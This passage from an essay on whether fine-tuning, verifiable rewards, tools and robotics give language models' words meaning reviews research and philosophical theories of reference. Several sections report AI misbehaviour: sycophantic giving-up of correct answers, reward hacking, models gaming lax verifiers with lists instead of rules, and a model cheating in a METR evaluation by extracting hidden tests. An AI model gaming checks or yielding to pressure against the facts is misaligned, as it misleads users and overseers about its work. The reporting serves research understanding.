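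The results were different when users objected in conversation. When a user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every fine-tuned version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. When the user proposed another answer, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as weakly held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance. If the models were treating the objection as evidence, they should have given up weakly held answers more readily.

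This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where base models abandon correct answers most often, but the methods differ. Yang and colleagues had simulated users give increasingly elaborate arguments and used another model to judge the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used short objections and read the probabilities of the answer letters. The safest conclusion is that fine-tuning makes models more compliant in at least some situations, but demonstrations may contribute to this as much as preferences do.

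### Whether the function can survive

A defender of the selection argument can accept all of these results. *The Vector Grounding Problem* stresses that an inaccurate model can still have states about the world, just as an animal's alarm can be about predators even when most alarms are false. Wen and colleagues' models may have such states and often misrepresent the world.

This reply answers the complaint that assistants make mistakes better than it answers the complaint that training rewards mistakes. Selection preserved the animal's alarm because predators were sometimes there and the true alarms saved its ancestors' lives. A model's altitude state would have a similar history only if answers that used it earned reward because altitude affects how water boils. This never happens on questions where raters share a misconception. The paper partly allows for this by limiting its claim to domains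 in which preference training has emphasized factual accuracy. Some of a model's states would then have functions that concern the subject, and others would have functions that concern people's opinions of it.

Developers can also tell raters to value truth, as OpenAI did, but instructions affect the model only through the choices raters then make. The raters behind Wen and colleagues' first reward model had unlimited time and instructions to do their best, and evaluators still accepted far more wrong answers after training. Raters' own knowledge is more promising, because they often know the answer or can find it. A rater who lives in London knows that it isn't in France and would mark down a model that said it was. On much of common knowledge, a model cannot reliably please people without tracking the facts. The problem is worst for difficult questions, where a model can most easily win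 approval by other means.

### A signal outside language and a signal about the subject

A rater's approval is a fact outside language even when it has nothing to do with truth, because it depends on the rater's mind as well as the text. A model could develop a state that tracks what raters like, and that state could be wrong, for example by predicting that raters will enjoy a joke they find tiresome. By the standards of the selection argument, this state would represent something in the world.

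The form-only premise is therefore false even for an assistant whose raters never check anything. But the selection argument was meant to show that a model's states can be about boiling points, and a signal about raters' tastes does not show that. We can tell the two kinds of signal apart by imagining that the fact is different while the question and both answers stay the same. If water on Everest boiled at 100 °C, the rater with the table would change her verdict, so her verdict is a signal about the subject matter. The rater who goes by what he learned at school would choose "100 °C" either way, so his verdict is a signal about him.

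In the octopus thought experiment, suppose A rewards every message about the coconut catapult that sounds encouraging. The octopus now receives a signal from outside language, and it could learn a good deal about A's moods. But if someone secretly replaced all the coconuts on the island with cabbages, the rewards would stay the same, so they don't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts. A reward for advice that worked would depend on the coconuts themselves, because their weight and shape affect how far the catapult throws them.

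Approval may be more useful for learning communicative intent, since intents are about what people want. When a user judges how an assistant has fixed her essay, she is judging whether it did what she wanted, and nobody could correct her by consulting a table of facts. The preference of a rater who just enjoys confident prose doesn't help either, because the user didn't ask for confidence.

### When another model gives the feedback

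A model that judges answers has no moods to influence its feedback, and unless it can look things up, it has no access to the boiling point of water beyond what people have written. It also has tendencies of its own. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined Olmo 3, which was trained on preference pairs. A GPT model had judged half of the pairs, and the other half favoured the answer from the larger of two models. The 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during this training, without any human having to approve of flattery. Yang and colleagues found much smaller increases for Olmo 3 on their benchmarks, which again suggests that the result depends heavily on how sycophancy is measured. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the other pairs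 alone.

A machine judge that learned only from text might help select a state in the assistant, even if it adds no information about the world. Suppose the judge has read enough good chemistry textbooks to prefer "about 70 °C" as the boiling point of water on Everest, and other answers for other heights. The assistant's altitude state then gains influence because it carries information about altitude, and it makes little difference to the state's history that the verdicts came from a machine. Someone who accepts the selection argument could say that the state therefore has a function that concerns the world. This would not answer Bender and Koller, though, because the judge adds nothing that its text lacked.

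The defender also has to accept the opposite case. If most of what the judge has read gives the boiling point of water as 100 °C at every altitude, the assistant's altitude state will lose influence, as it did with the rater who never checked. More verdicts from the same judge will weaken it further, because no step in the process measures the temperature of water boiling on a mountain.

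## Feedback from tests, tools and environments

A judge that has only read about boiling water can pass on the mistakes in its books. Running a program, by contrast, shows what the program does, even if everyone who read the code expected something else. Developers use such results as rewards, and one of Bender and Koller's thought experiments helps to show what these rewards might add to the text of the code.

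### From reading code to running it

Bender and Koller expect that a model trained on Java code without sample inputs and outputs would be unable to execute it. They think the text of a program, apart from any unit tests, contains no information about how to execute it.

The same point applies to Python, which is easier to read. Suppose a user wants a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and a model writes this:

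```
def add_up(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n):
        total += i
    return total
```

The code looks right, but in Python range(4) produces 0, 1, 2, 3, so add_up(4) returns 6 instead of 10. A test that expects 10 fails, and the model gets a reward of 0. If the model writes range(n + 1) instead, the function returns 10 and the reward is 1.

This reward is about the subject matter in the same sense as the verdict of a rater who consults a table of boiling points. If range(4) had counted from 1 to 4, the first program would have passed with the same request and the same code, and nobody would have had to notice the difference. A learner that gets this reward therefore receives evidence about meaning, in Bender and Koller's sense, that the model in their thought experiment lacks. A person still supplies the expected answer of 10, and if that answer were mistaken, the test would reward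 the wrong program.

### A training loop without raters

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, documents an unusually clean case, an experimental model called R1-Zero. Its developers took a base model, skipped instruction tuning, and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. One round of training works as follows:

1. The model receives a question and writes 16 responses, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
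2. A program scores them. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. There is a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The program compares each response's reward r with the rewards of the whole group, which gives its advantage, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
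4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. A cap limits the effect of any one update, and there is a small KL penalty.

If all 16 responses have the right format and 4 of them are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single correct response among 16 would have an advantage of 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If the model gets all 16 right or all 16 wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

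R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step, and generated about 5.3 million responses in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Nobody had shown the model how to reason, but during training its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives.

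These figures are strong evidence that rewarding a model only for a correct final answer can improve it a great deal. They are weaker evidence about the Java case, because the reward in mathematics comes from comparing the answer with a stored number, not from running a program the model wrote. If the answer key had contained an error, training would have rewarded R1-Zero for repeating it. The base model could already solve some of the problems, so it had learned at least part of the mathematics in pretraining.

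The developers avoided learned reward models for these problems because they had found such models prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns reward without accomplishing the intended task. For R1, the version meant for general use, they trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons that another DeepSeek model had judged. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since longer training on them risked reward hacking.

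### Predicting what a program will do

A test result shows only whether a program passed. In *CWM*, the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) gave a model much more of what the Java learner lacked. The team argues that a good programmer has to know what code does as well as what it looks like, which is close to Bender and Koller's distinction. It ran over 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of their variables line by line. Its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM) then learned to predict these records from the code. For add_up(4), the record shows the total going from 0 to 1, 3 and 6.

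The finished model scores 94.3% on a benchmark that tests whether it can predict what a Python function returns for a given input. This score reflects all of the model's training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the execution records, but it does show that asking a language model to execute an unfamiliar program is no longer ridiculous.

The records are text, and CWM learned from them by predicting the next token. By Bender and Koller's definition it was still a language model at that stage, although its data included the inputs and outputs that the two had withheld. A learner can therefore get evidence about what code does without reward, though training with reward adds results for the model's own programs.

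CWM later went through reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, but its developers left out RLHF because they were not building a general chatbot. Any argument that fine-tuning takes models beyond form only because people judge the answers would not apply to a system like this.

### Acting in a world made of text

Programs are an easy case because their meaning is their behaviour. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) studied a case closer to ordinary language in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They built BabyAI-Text, a simulated room that an agent knows only through written descriptions. The agent gets a goal such as "go to the red ball", chooses one of six commands such as "turn left" or "pick up", and reads a description of what is now in front of it. It earns a reward if it reaches the goal. In RLHF, by contrast,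 nothing outside the text responds to each new word.

The agent was Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 780 million parameters. At each step, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to the words of each command, and chose a command according to those probabilities. They trained it for 1.5 million steps on a mix of tasks, in rooms that also held eight irrelevant objects. It succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version that kept only the word vectors from the pretrained network stayed below 20% throughout.

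This fits Michael's octopus, which learned most of its colour vocabulary underwater and the rest on land. Neither pretraining nor the room was enough on its own for good results, but a model that had already learned how words relate to one another needed fairly little contact with the room.

Carta and colleagues call the result "functional grounding". They mean that a model's internal processing of symbols fits how an environment behaves, so that the model can predict and control what happens there. They tested how far this went by changing the words:

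| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Nouns that did not occur in training, such as "tree" | No loss |
| Invented names, such as "faze dax" | Success falls by 13% |
| Synonyms for the commands, such as "move ahead" for "go forward" | Success falls by 87%, to 0.12 |
| Everything in French, on the simplest task | 0.02, against 0.30 for random moves |

Carta and colleagues think the first two results support the idea that the model had grounded words for the layout of the room, such as "in front" and "steps". The results provide much less evidence about nouns. To reach an object with an invented name, such as a "faze dax", the model only has to find the same two words in the description and move towards whatever they label, which it can do without knowing what a ball is.

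The synonyms caused problems even for the layout words. Training helped somewhat, since the untrained model scored only 0.01, but someone who knew what "go forward" means would have little trouble when the command became "move ahead". Much of what the model learned was evidently tied to particular strings.

The researchers also compared acting with imitation. They trained another copy of Flan-T5 on 400,000 moves by a program that always reached its goal. This copy was in roughly the octopus's position, because it learned from a record of someone else's successes. On the simplest task it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 82% for a copy that had acted for 400,000 steps itself and 30% for random moves. Acting seems to have helped, but the imitator's figure has a margin of error of 7 points, and imitation alone produced most of the improvement over random moves.

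Later work has concentrated on larger and more varied environments. *CWM*'s developers had language-model agents edit files and run commands to fix bugs in more than 3,000 software projects, and collected 3 million of these episodes. CWM learned to predict the agents' actions and many of the computer's responses. The developers kept the failed attempts because a failure also shows how the environment behaves. *From Word to World* (2025) studies language models as simulators of text environments. It concludes that reliable simulators need experience of varied behaviour, and that they need more data and larger models as the environment becomes more complex. A single room with six commands may have been too narrow for the synonyms to work.

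### Files, bank accounts and coconuts

Bender and Koller can't easily object that a simulated room is not the world, because they say that communicative intents may be about abstract worlds, such as "bank accounts, computer file systems". Coding agents work in a world of this kind. When an agent renames draft.txt at a user's request, it changes the file that the user's words were about, and it can list the folder afterwards to see whether the name has changed.

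Suppose the file is an inventory that says there are 40 coconuts on A's island. If the agent changes the 40 to 50, it changes only the file. If someone replaced every coconut with a cabbage, the inventory would stay the same and no test would fail. The agent's information about coconuts still comes from things people wrote. A bank balance is different because the bank's records largely determine it, so an agent that can make a transfer acts on the balance itself.

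Even with files, an agent can act on the right kind of thing and still misunderstand the request. If a user with two old drafts says "delete the old draft", the agent may delete the wrong one, and the command will still succeed. Tayal and colleagues point out that a more detailed instruction helps only if it corresponds precisely enough to actions the agent can carry out.

They describe an agent that fixes a reported bug. The bug report sets the goal, and the project's tests in effect serve as the reward. The agent writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and developers can later train the model on its successes and failures. This is the kind of hypothesis testing the octopus lacked, and it happens within a single task, but the hypotheses are mostly about the code. The agent may also blame the wrong line even when the error message is accurate. Fields where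 no program can check the answer have no comparable feedback.

### Vision, language and action

A system needs some way to detect or handle coconuts if it is to connect the word "coconut" to them by a route other than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither a camera nor a robot body is enough by itself. In their post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they take a more favourable view of recent vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these models on combinations of images, language, readings of the robot's position, records of its movements and descriptions of tasks. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, training preserves some of the models' internal states because they help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world.

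How well this argument works depends on what the training rewards. If a robot keeps trying to load a coconut into a catapult and training favours the attempts that succeed, the coconut's weight and shape affect which states survive. Secretly replacing the coconuts with cabbages would change the results. If the robot only learns to reproduce recorded movements, it succeeds by matching the recording, much as CLIP succeeds by matching captions. A state that tracks coconuts may still help the robot match the recording if the recorded attempts mostly succeeded, but the same argument could be made for models that learn only from text.

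Handling things also teaches only part of a vocabulary. A robot may learn a good deal about "heavy", "rope" and "coconut" this way, but it will still depend on text for "uranium" or "election".

### Passing the check without doing the task

Tests are also imperfect because they can accept wrong answers. If the only test of add_up is that add_up(4) returns 10, a function that always returns 10 passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training against a fixed check with gaps of this kind. Training makes the wrong answers that pass more common, so the average reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls.

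In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a case of this using logic puzzles. A model reads descriptions of several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A check that only tests whether the answer sorts these trains correctly accepts both the list and the rule. The researchers therefore ran each answer again after renaming the trains and cars but leaving the colours alone, which makes a list of names fail but not a real rule.

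They found such lists only in models trained with verifiable rewards (OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Olmo 3), not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. The models produced 40 in the easier half of the puzzles and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so a controlled experiment is more informative. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model with Olmo 3's procedure, changing only the check. The gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing under the lax check, but stayed near zero under the check that renamed the trains. The lax check could not favour states that track colour over states that track names, just as feeding in a pond with no pellets does not determine whether a frog detects flies or small dark things. The study covers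 a single kind of puzzle, but it shows that a check can select for the wrong thing even when no human opinion is involved.

Developers try to close these gaps in advance. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a check for programs that work out the layout of a web page. The check gives credit for an element only if all its values are correct, because one value is right for most elements and a program could otherwise get credit by repeating it. Another check, for interpreters, includes programs that should stop with an error, so an interpreter that never reports errors cannot pass.

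The problem persists in the most capable models. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In some attempts, the model cheated by extracting information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

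Cheating of this sort is poor evidence that a model has understood what the user wanted, or at least that it acts on that understanding, but it does not show that the model is ignorant of what code does. A model that writes "return 10" uses how "return" works, and one that extracts hidden tests must successfully handle actual files and programs. Rewards from tests may therefore be more reliable at giving a model internal states about the computer than at teaching it to infer what a user intends.

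### The model and its tools

Many assistants now combine a language model with search, stored notes and programs it can run. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content: the model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They leave the question open, but suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories and roles.

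A tool can remove the pressure on a model to represent the subject itself. Suppose an assistant has a search tool and developers reward it for correct answers. It answers a question about the boiling point of water on Everest by looking it up. The page it finds is accurate, so the reward depends on how water boils. But training changes only the model, and it may strengthen a state that tracks which questions are worth looking up. The system as a whole would then give the right temperature, even though the model might have no state about altitude that helps it answer.

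Researchers could investigate this by taking the tool away. CWM can often predict what a program returns without running it, so at least some of the information about execution is in the model. If an assistant could say "about 70 °C" only with a search engine attached, it would make more sense to look for the content in the web page and in how the system uses it.

Stored notes raise the same difficulty over time. If an agent writes down where a project keeps its tests and someone later moves them, the note becomes wrong even though the model has not changed. On the selection account, the model may have learned to write and use such notes, while a note gets its content from its function for the agent. Bender and Koller's form-only premise is about a model's training data, so it does not settle whether a system understands a request when some of the information it needs is in a file.

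## Accounts on which fine-tuning makes no difference

On several theories, fine-tuning makes no difference to whether a language model's sentences have meaning. Suppose a base model receives the first half of an encyclopedia page on logic and writes "Peano was a mathematician." The assistant that developers made from it writes the same sentence when a student asks who Peano was. Only the assistant was trained on feedback, which might seem to make its sentence more likely to be meaningful. But on some of these theories, the base model's sentence is already about Peano. On others, neither sentence means anything to the system that wrote it, and no training on text and ratings could change that.

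Researchers have long disagreed about whether base models can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Names with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask why a sentence can refer to a person when someone writes it but not when it appears by accident. In their example, a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and ants crawling through sand happen to trace the same words. Luke's message is about Peano, but the ants' pattern isn't about anyone.

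Luke's knowledge can't be the reason his "Peano" refers to Peano. He has read only one sentence about Peano, which falsely credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But his message is about Peano, and it is false.

This is a standard argument for externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made it famous. In one of Putnam's examples, a man who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "This is a beech." He has said something false, so his word "beech" refers to beeches even though he couldn't pick one out. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back, through other people, to Peano, while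 the ants' pattern has no such history.

For language models, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A word refers to whatever its history of use in the speaker's community leads back to, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about it.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
3. Therefore, if the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its "Peano" refers to Peano.

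None of this requires fine-tuning. Even if the training text is only form, that form has a history, and the model, like Luke, does not need to know it.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. They also note that Bender and Koller's main argument is about whether a model can learn the relation between form and meaning, while theirs is about whether its words stand in that relation. Both arguments could succeed, since the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus could never find one.

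Fine-tuning could still matter to whether a model belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen's evidence for counting ChatGPT as a member is that it talks and interacts in ordinary ways, which a base model often does not. They mention an earlier paper in which Patrick Butlin defended reference for chatbots but not for language models. But Luke picked up the name by reading a single sentence, so conversational skill doesn't seem essential.

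### Whether history is enough

Kripke added a condition that may be harder for a language model to meet. A person who inherits a name's reference must intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the required intention must be very slight, since small children refer to things without any thought of speech communities, but they leave open whether a model could have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye later argued that a model cannot have even an implicit intention of this kind.

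Others try to explain how a model's names refer without assuming that the model has the intention. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states in our sense and argues that names in their output still refer, because training can pass on the reference that the names had in the training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to those human chains of communication and explains their reference by the designers' intentions instead.

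Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's book *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also starts from Kripke's picture. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the book's proposal, a name in a system's output can denote the main source of the information the system received in training. They object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer were the main source of what a model learned under that name, a chatbot that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. A defender could reply that the relevant information is what the model uses in this conversation, but would then have to explain how the model distinguishes one Muhammad from another.

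Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply in *Computational Linguistics*, rejects the first premise. He draws on work about contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing is the case rather than another. These can leave a lot unexplained. The address on an envelope explains why a letter went to Leeds rather than London, but not why there is a postal service. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid people call "water" is not H₂O but a lookalike, XYZ. Similarly, the history of our word "water" may explain why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything at all.

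Ostertag concludes that a word's history does not generally ground its reference. If he is right, a model's "Peano" could have the same history as Luke's and still lack whatever else makes a name refer. Mandelkern and Linzen also require membership of a speech community, but they haven't shown that models belong to one.

In their commentary *On the referential capacity of language models*, the language scientists Baggio and Murphy question how much of language the argument covers. They point out that its examples are names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". "Democracy" has a history too, but they doubt that this history leads back to an object. They have the same doubt about "mathematics", so the argument may work better for "Peano" than for the rest of the sentence "Peano was a mathematician." The reference of "here" depends on the speaker's location, and it is hard to say where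 a language model is located.

Baggio and Murphy also object, more fundamentally, that words do not refer to things at all. In their view, people refer to things by using words, and doing so requires intentions and a model of the world. A defender of inherited reference can answer that some sense of "refer" must apply to words, or we could not say that a machine-written biography of Peano contains falsehoods. Baggio and Murphy recognize this problem and suggest that a text can be *about* Peano even if neither the model nor its words refer to him, because it has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it. This weaker notion applies equally to sentences from a base model and from an assistant.

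### A language that already has meaning

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks that much of the debate wrongly relies on theories of how mental states, such as beliefs, come to be about something. He thinks it should use theories of how words do, which can assume that a language already exists. Grindrod finds it implausible that models are sources of mental content, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument would require. But he argues that this doesn't make their outputs meaningless, because the words belong to a language that people had already given meaning. He applies two theories of the second kind.

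On the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, a naming practice has producers, who know the bearer and keep the name attached to the right person, and consumers, who rely on them. Peano's family and colleagues were producers. He died in 1932, so almost everyone who uses his name today is a consumer, and in this respect a model is no worse off than a student who asks about him. Grindrod accepts that on this account a model cannot be a producer. This may not hold as firmly for agents, since an agent that creates a file, names it and keeps track of it under that name looks rather like a producer.

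The other is Ruth Millikan's theory, on which words have functions much as hearts do. People keep repeating a word because it has helped speakers and hearers coordinate, for example by directing a hearer's thoughts to Peano. Later uses inherit that function. The function belongs to the word, whereas on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account it belongs to a state inside the model. A word that a base model repeats therefore has its function without any feedback.

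Grindrod says that a parrot trained to make the sounds of "Nero played while Rome burned" has not thereby used the sentence meaningfully. This is a problem for this approach because the parrot's sounds also come from a public language, so copying words that already have meaning isn't enough. The most obvious difference is that a model uses "Peano" in new sentences, in mostly the same contexts as people do, while the parrot repeats one string. If this difference makes the model's use meaningful, then meaning depends partly on skill, which fine-tuning can improve, though a base model may already have enough of it.

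A weaker view treats the model as something like a library. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald distinguish the basic meaning of an author's original words from the derivative meaning of copies. A program that picks single words according to how common they are could pass on the name "Peano", but if it happened to produce "Peano was a mathematician", the whole sentence would not have derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models, unlike this program, can produce entirely new sentences that have derivative meaning.

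Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote, but they deny that a language model preserves meaning in this way. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, pretraining would presumably produce the same model. Fine-tuning would not obviously change this, since one could suppose that the community's ratings were the same too. But that supposition is very artificial, because people in the community would have to write the same sentences as we do, and approve of the same answers, while meaning something else by nearly all of them.

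### Meaning from relations among concepts

The theories so far agree that meaning requires a link between words and things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that for many words this link is not what matters most. Nobody has considered everything that could be a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an entry in an online account, and we would still recognize it because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. People can also understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists.

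Conceptual role theory holds that a word's meaning is largely the role its concept plays among other concepts. Text gives clues to these relations because people use them when they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. If a base model's internal states link Peano to arithmetic, axioms and proof in roughly the way ours do, the model has part of the meaning of the name "Peano".

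Piantadosi and Hill say that determining what a system means requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, and that knowing its architecture, training data or objective is not enough. So they reject the form-only premise as a test of meaning, for base models and assistants alike. On this view, fine-tuning matters only if it changes those relations, and then it adds to a meaning that was already there. They compare this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which enriched people's concept of water although the word already had meaning.

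The usual objection is that relations alone don't determine what they are relations between. Piantadosi and Hill's theory works best for logical words such as "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the example of an AND-gate, a simple circuit whose output is 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The circuit's structure doesn't determine what the two values stand for. They could stand for true and false, or for any other pair of states, such as bright and dim. If 1 is read as "false" and 0 as "true", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same circuit computes "or".

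Peano's axioms have the same feature. They describe the natural numbers purely by their relations, as a first number followed by a second, and so on. Bertrand Russell pointed out that 100, 101, 102 and so on satisfy the axioms just as well as 0, 1, 2 and so on. This may not matter much for numbers, since many philosophers think a number is just a place in such a structure. It matters more for the name "Peano". The one thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel, so if that belief fixed the meaning of the name, Luke would be talking about the wrong man. Piantadosi and Hill allow that reference is part of the meaning of some words, presumably including names. For those words, relations learned from text would not be enough.

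### Recognizing and handling things

Stevan Harnad, whose dictionary puzzle Bender and Koller used, holds that an assistant has the same problem as its base model. He answered Coelho Mollo and Millière in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog, Skywritings. He admits he only skimmed their paper, and he comments mainly on its abstract. For Harnad, a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognize and manipulate the things it refers to, as "apples" is for a person who can pick out apples and do things with them.

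Most words can be learned from definitions alone. Harnad and his colleagues found that a person who already understood about 1,000 suitable words could learn all the others in a dictionary this way. But those first 1,000 have to get their meaning in some other way, because their definitions would only lead the learner from one unknown word to another. A blind person can learn a lot about colour from sighted people, but according to Harnad this works because she connects their words to her own experience.

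Coelho Mollo and Millière claimed in their abstract that models trained with RLHF have the right causal and historical relations to the world. Harnad replies that the right relation is the capacity to recognize and handle things, which no such model has. A rater's verdict may make a model's answers about apples more accurate, but it still can't pick out an apple. A robot that learned to recognize and handle enough things would "have a shot at it". A coding agent that can find and rename a file would probably not satisfy Harnad, because he asks for a connection to the physical world.

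Harnad and the externalists may not disagree, since he asks whether words mean anything to the model, and Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words refer. But Luke's case is awkward for Harnad's account of how people learn words for things they have had no direct contact with. Nobody alive is likely to have met Peano, so on that account the name has to be grounded indirectly, through descriptions. If Luke's only description is "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", it picks out Gödel instead of Peano. Harnad could add that the name's history also matters, but a model's words can share that history.

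### An encounter that matters to the organism

Cojocariu goes further than Harnad. He thinks that adding a camera or other sensors would not be enough, because a connection to the world has to come before words. A cat tracking a mouse has this connection, since its whole body responds to the mouse's position and speed, and the mouse matters to it. A child who learns the word "cat" has usually met some cats already, and attaches the word to what she retains from those encounters. Cojocariu claims that this order cannot be reversed, so a system that begins with language can never gain the connection later.

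Cojocariu argues against the selection account of fine-tuning. A frog's states come to be about flies, and the same frog goes hungry if it gets them wrong. RLHF splits these roles between the rater, who has the connection to the world, and the model, which receives a score for its text. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows the rater's grounding without acquiring any of its own.

Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers on Mars who bring along a language model from Earth. Gravity on Mars is 0.38 times Earth's, so the settlers' associations with "heavy" gradually change, and "outside" comes to mean a place where people die without a suit. The model's advice to someone who feels tense is still to step outside for some fresh air. He says the model will change only when the settlers' writing gets into its training data, because it tracks text about a world rather than the world itself.

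The example shows that the model depends on other people for its information, but it is less clear that this stops its words from referring. A person on Earth who knew Mars only from old letters would make similar mistakes, and her words would still be about the planet. A frog in a pond full of pellets might keep snapping at them, but nobody would conclude that frogs have no connection to flies. Feedback could also correct the model before the settlers had written much, because they would reject its advice about fresh air. Cojocariu can answer that the frog and the letter-reader have had encounters of their own, while the model has had none. But then the argument depends on requiring such encounters, and the model's outdated advice adds little to it.

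It is also hard to see what could count against Cojocariu's view, because he holds that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from sufficiently good mastery of language. He reports that models represent sentences about direct experience, such as one about a dog jumping onto a couch, differently from general statements about dogs. He takes this difference as a trace left by the people who wrote the sentences, though someone else might take it as a sign that models have picked up something of the difference between meeting a dog and reading about dogs.

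### The same sentence twice

Suppose the base model in the Peano example often wrote "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Raters who knew this was false preferred "Peano was a mathematician", and fine-tuning made that sentence more common. On the inherited-reference view, the name already referred to Peano before fine-tuning, and the raters only made the model's statements about him true more often. Without that assumption, it is hard to say what the first sentence got wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that the sentence got its meaning from the raters who corrected it.

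On the function-based view, the corrections might have given some state in the assistant the function of tracking facts about Peano. On the intention-based view, it matters whether the assistant wants the student to believe something, and we can't tell that from the training record. On Harnad's view, neither system can connect enough of its words to things for the sentence to mean anything to it.

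Reference that is this easy to achieve may not show much about the model. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that appealing to history alone can make reference look "too thin", as if it were just a connection from a word, through the training data, to a person and an object. The base model and the assistant both have that connection, although they differ greatly in how well they answer questions about Peano.

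The table applies each theory to three kinds of system. Many of the entries for agents are inferences from a theory's premises, because much of this literature is about text-only models and chatbots.

| Theory | Base model | Assistant trained on preferences | Agent trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited reference (Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch) | Names refer if the model counts as part of a speech community; Koch thinks they can refer without any mental states | Same, though ordinary conversation may strengthen the case for membership | Same |
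| Public language (Grindrod) | Words have the meanings they already have in the language | Same | Same, and the agent might introduce names of its own, for example for files |
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Partial meaning, as far as its internal relations resemble ours | Same, plus or minus whatever training changes in those relations | Same, and acting may add further relations |
| Intention-based (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | No literal meaning, because the model lacks the required intentions | Still none in their view, though reward training weakens one of their reasons | None unless the agent has the required intentions; pursuing a goal is not enough |
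| Function-based (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Possible where prediction selects for tracking the world; the best case is board games | Yes, where the feedback depends on the facts; elsewhere, states may track approval | Yes, for whatever the outcome depends on, such as files and programs |
| Direct grounding (Harnad) | No | No | No for an agent that handles only text; possible for a robot that can recognize and handle enough things |
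| Concerned encounter (Cojocariu) | No | No, because only the rater has the connection to the world | No, because nothing is at stake for the agent |
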